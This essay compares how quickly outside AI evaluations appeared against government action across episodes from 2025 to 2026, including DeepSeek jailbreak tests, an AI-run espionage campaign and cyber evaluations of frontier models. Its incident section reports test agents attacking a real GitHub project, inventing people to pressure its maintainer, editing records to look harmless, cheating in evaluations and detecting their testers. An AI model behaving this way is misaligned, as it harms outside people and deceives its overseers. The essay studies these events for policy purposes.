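Since 2025, outside researchers have published evidence about some new AI threats within two weeks. Governments sometimes acted soon afterwards, though not necessarily because of the evidence. Five episodes have dates exact enough to compare. Times are counted from the day a new model was released or announced, or from when an attack began or was noticed.

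### DeepSeek, 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 31 January the security company Cisco, working with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, published a test of whether R1 would refuse harmful requests. The team drew 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and R1 refused none, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. By 2 February, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) had reported the result to business readers.

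The researchers could work this quickly because they didn't need anyone's permission to use R1 and the prompts already existed. But the 100% failure rate made R1 sound more unusual than it was. ITPro reported that on the same kind of test, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had failed 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%, and OpenAI's o1-preview only 26%. If each model received 50 prompts, Llama refused two and R1 refused none, a difference too small to rank the two models.

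Some governments acted just as fast, for reasons that did not require testing how DeepSeek's model responded to harmful prompts. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 January, the day before Cisco published, because the company had not properly explained how it handled that data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February on national security grounds.

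The US government's evaluation took much longer. Werner (2025), in *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, published the results on 30 September. That was 253 days after R1's release, but only 69 days after President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for such evaluations. CAISI compared R1 and two newer DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The results were therefore not limited to R1, which DeepSeek had already replaced.

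CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so the early warnings had not deterred many users.

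US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to argue that relying on such models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The findings may well be accurate, but they supported a policy of beating Chinese AI that the administration had chosen before CAISI ran the tests.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

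In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for about ten days, closed accounts and warned the organisations affected. On 13 November it announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in only for a handful of important decisions.

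Outsiders could test whether Claude Code was capable of such an attack, since anyone could buy access to it. But they could not confirm who the attackers were, how many organisations they had entered or what share of the work AI had done. That share also depends on what counts as work, because a person may still make every important decision when an agent types nine commands out of ten.

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations could have looked for in their own logs, and several security researchers complained about this. Within a day, Anthropic corrected its implausible claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. It also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented login details that did not work, which a company trying only to impress readers might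 have left out.

On 26 November a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. That was about ten weeks after the company first noticed the campaign and 13 days after it told the public. Officials may have acted earlier in private, because Anthropic had contacted the authorities during its investigation. No independent study had appeared by 26 November, so the committee had to rely on the company's account.

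### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its first results on the model six days later. AISI later called this work pre-deployment testing, so it probably began before the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

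AISI also had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site. But it got stuck in the site's office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

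Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that on 13 May AISI published results for a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. The rise from three to six could be due to chance, but a single completion of "Cooling Tower" was enough to show that the model could do it. AISI concluded that a developer can change a model enough to make an evaluation out of date without releasing the model under a new name.

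OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April too, and it completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. AISI published its evaluation of the model between 28 April and 5 May, judging by the dates of neighbouring posts on its blog. An official who read both evaluations would have known within a month of the Mythos announcement that models from more than one company posed the danger.

Some people still suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) aimed to collect all the public evidence, including the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. It appeared on 11 June, nine days after the US government issued its executive order on the subject.

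### The US executive order of June 2026

Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's later change of course to the Mythos model and reports that officials were considering a review process similar to one Britain was developing. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved Mythos users, on 30 April. This was 23 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 17 days after AISI's first results.

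The White House then prepared an executive order and invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, telephoned him that morning (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system and help China catch up. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken with the president.

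Trump signed the order on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft, but it differs on early access to models, which matters to evaluators. The draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before their release, whereas the final version allows up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners.

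The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design classified tests of models' cyber skills and a voluntary framework for access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to fall under the framework. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can choose to share nothing with universities. The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

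Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The shorter period also makes the work more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would be examining about six models at once with a 90-day period, but about two with a 30-day period.

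None of this gives independent researchers access to a model. The order does require the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money for AI tools that detect software flaws. This could help some security researchers, but it doesn't cover studies of what attackers can do with a new model.

Görgen objects that the order puts intelligence agencies in charge of work that scientists should do in public. These agencies do not have to release their evaluations under freedom of information law, so a model could pass or fail without anyone outside the government learning why. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that classified tests would give officials some power to favour particular companies, but they still prefer a written procedure over private arrangements for access that vary from case to case.

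Ten days after signing the order, the government imposed the foreign access ban that briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only three days earlier, too recently for most outside teams to have tested it properly. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it could preview how the administration would regulate AI.

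### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, the heads of cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, jointly warned business leaders that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). They asked companies to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can reach important systems and rehearse for a breach.

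The officials did not name a model or cite an evaluation, and they acknowledged that the actions they recommended were not new. AISI had given companies similar advice ten weeks earlier, in its first report on Mythos Preview. AISI's tests may have influenced the warning's urgent tone, since it regularly shares results with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief executive signed the warning. The tests seem to have had little effect on the advice itself, which security agencies have given for many years.

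### Open-weight models, summer 2026

AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, based mainly on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short exercises and also had them attack simulated networks. On the exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On one of the networks, "The Last Ones", it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network comparison because it has only a few networks to test on.

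AISI published its evidence on GLM-5.2 between 7 and 21 July, one to seven weeks after the model came out in June. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, reported by NIST, also found a gap, with the Pro version scoring 32% on a set of hacking exercises, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

Small teams could do much of this work. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost less than the average rapid grant from BlueDot Impact. Researchers would not need special approval, and AISI got around V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The same low prices and weak safeguards also help attackers.

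AISI and CAISI were even faster with Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They published a preliminary joint assessment on or about 23 July, finding that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The developer was planning to release the weights at the end of the month, so the evidence was available before that irreversible step.

It is unclear what a government could have done if the result had been alarming. The US order depends on developers volunteering for review, and a Chinese company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Officials could still have used the week to warn hospitals or power companies. No government appears to have publicly linked a decision to either assessment.

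### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour, but the agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

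AISI's *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. However, the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A single unusual run may therefore have made several others more likely.

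The most persistent agent invented several people to pressure the software project's volunteer maintainer. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone.

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off some of the developers' safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the agents were also not explicitly told what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the exercise without going beyond it. AISI could not yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave with ordinary customers.

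AI companies reported similar cases that summer. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The public knows about these cases mainly from the developers' own accounts.

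Outsiders could check more of the AISI incident because some of it happened in public. GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its rules, and it helped remove what they had left behind. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, but the review's scope was still undecided when the report came out. AISI's posts up to 26 October include several follow-ups of its own but no announcement of METR's findings.

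By 28 September, 62 days after discovering the incident, AISI had built simulations to test whether other models would attempt the same kind of attack. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the company's earlier models.

### The dates compared

| Episode | First sign | First public evidence from outside the developer | First known government action | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
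| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January (11 days) | Italian order, 30 January (10 days) | Action |
| Espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025 | None by the time Congress acted | Request to testify, 26 November (about 10 weeks) | Action |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | AISI's results, 13 April (6 days) | US block on wider access, 30 April (23 days) | Evidence |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI's results, 7–21 July (1–7 weeks) | None linked to the results | – |
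| AISI test incident | 25 July 2026 | AISI's report, 4 August (10 days) | AISI stops its tests, 28 July (3 days) | Action, by the same body |

The fast studies came from teams that already had tests and access to what they studied, as with the worms and software flaws. Outsiders had no access to the records of the espionage campaign.

### Whether the evidence changed any decisions

Mythos Preview is the only one of these episodes in which independent public evidence clearly preceded a government decision, and even that evidence may not be what persuaded officials. Anthropic had already alarmed them by announcing that its model was too dangerous for general release, and AISI's results followed less than a week later. American officials may also have had their own classified results. AISI's results most likely mattered because a public institute had confirmed a claim that could otherwise have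 been taken for marketing.

The history of the executive order also suggests that evidence had limited influence. AISI published its stronger results for Mythos Preview on 13 May. Eight days later Trump cancelled the signing, and 12 days after that he signed a version with a shorter access period. Political pressure explains both changes better than anything researchers published in those weeks. Sacks and others opposed the order, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly supported it, and more than 60 of Trump's political allies had asked him to make testing mandatory. The evidence about Mythos probably helped bring the subject to Trump's attention, and bargaining then determined what he signed.

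Early evidence may not lead to a fast response. AISI overlooked the implications of its own results, and busy ministers probably could too. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its test systems had worked out which organisation was running the test. On 21 July it reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Both findings suggested that agents would look for routes their testers had not intended, yet four days after the second report AISI's agents still had open access to the internet. AISI admits that it did not reconsider this risk quickly enough. After the incident, it began to introduce tighter network controls and live monitoring.

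Still, an evaluation can matter even when it confirms what officials already believe, though its effect is then hard to see. If AISI had found that Mythos Preview was no better than Opus 4.6, the White House might have lost interest in an executive order.

### What data would tell the difference

Counting how often governments act after early evidence appears would not show whether the evidence influenced them. Suppose governments act on six out of ten new threats whatever researchers publish. Action will then follow six out of ten early reports, even if no official reads them. Measuring the effect of early evidence would require comparing threats that had it with similar threats that did not. If early evidence raised the rate of action from 60% to 80%, a study would need about 80 threats in each group to detect the difference reliably. There have been far too few comparable AI threats for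 that.

Records from inside governments would help more. If a ministry logged when it received each evaluation and kept dated drafts of its decisions, historians could see whether a draft changed after an evaluation arrived. The two known versions of the US order show that the access period fell from 90 days to 30, but not who asked for the change or which test results they had seen. Intelligence agencies may keep such records secret for decades.

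Officials could also write down in advance how they would respond to each possible test result. Before AISI tests a new model, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre could record that it will issue a public warning if the model completes "Cooling Tower" and will otherwise leave its advice unchanged. If the Centre then issued the warning even though the model had failed, the record would show that its decision had not depended on the test result. Officials may dislike giving up their freedom to weigh other considerations, but the note need not be binding and they could keep it private for a year.

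Reassuring results are especially useful for judging whether research influences government decisions, because a government that only wants support for its plans will publicise alarming findings and ignore the rest. Researchers could look for cases in which officials dropped or relaxed a measure because a model proved less capable than they had feared. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 would be a good place to start.

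An experiment could test what persuades smaller organisations to act, though it would not show what persuades a president. An institute could adapt the Heartbleed researchers' method by randomly dividing local councils or hospitals into two groups and sending both a briefing about a new AI threat, including test results for only one group. This would show whether detailed evidence leads to more action than a general warning, while still warning every organisation.

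### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration on evaluating frontier models, their developers' responsibilities and sharing alerts.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies. The counts may differ because the declaration remained open to new supporters (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). Four non-profit organisations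 also signed, including the AI safety groups LawZero and SaferAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the initial signatories, although Bessent had taken part in the discussion.

The signatories promised to develop a common evaluation framework and to publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. They also agreed to create a public collection of testing methods and results. The collection could save independent teams some time by letting them reuse methods that others had already tried. It would also give historians dated evidence to compare with government decisions. But each signatory can apparently decide for itself which findings are sensitive, and results about cyberattacks are among the most likely to be withheld.

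Developers agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate", in line with their existing arrangements. A university that Anthropic or OpenAI had already refused therefore gained no clear right to access. The declaration provides neither funding nor a legal safe harbour for independent research. Governments did promise confidential channels for employees and others to report serious risks without retaliation.

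The signatories called rapid alert systems essential and recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and cases in which people lose control of an AI system. But they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help and what it might cover. They did not set a deadline for reporting incidents or name an organisation to receive the reports.

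CeSIA, which had helped write the Paris Peace Forum's white paper on research funding, complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk and no penalties for companies that break their promises. Supporters can reply that a stricter text would have attracted fewer signatures, and that even a voluntary standard format would improve on today's scattered results. A fair early test will be whether the next signatory to have a serious incident tells the others within days and lets someone independent examine what happened.
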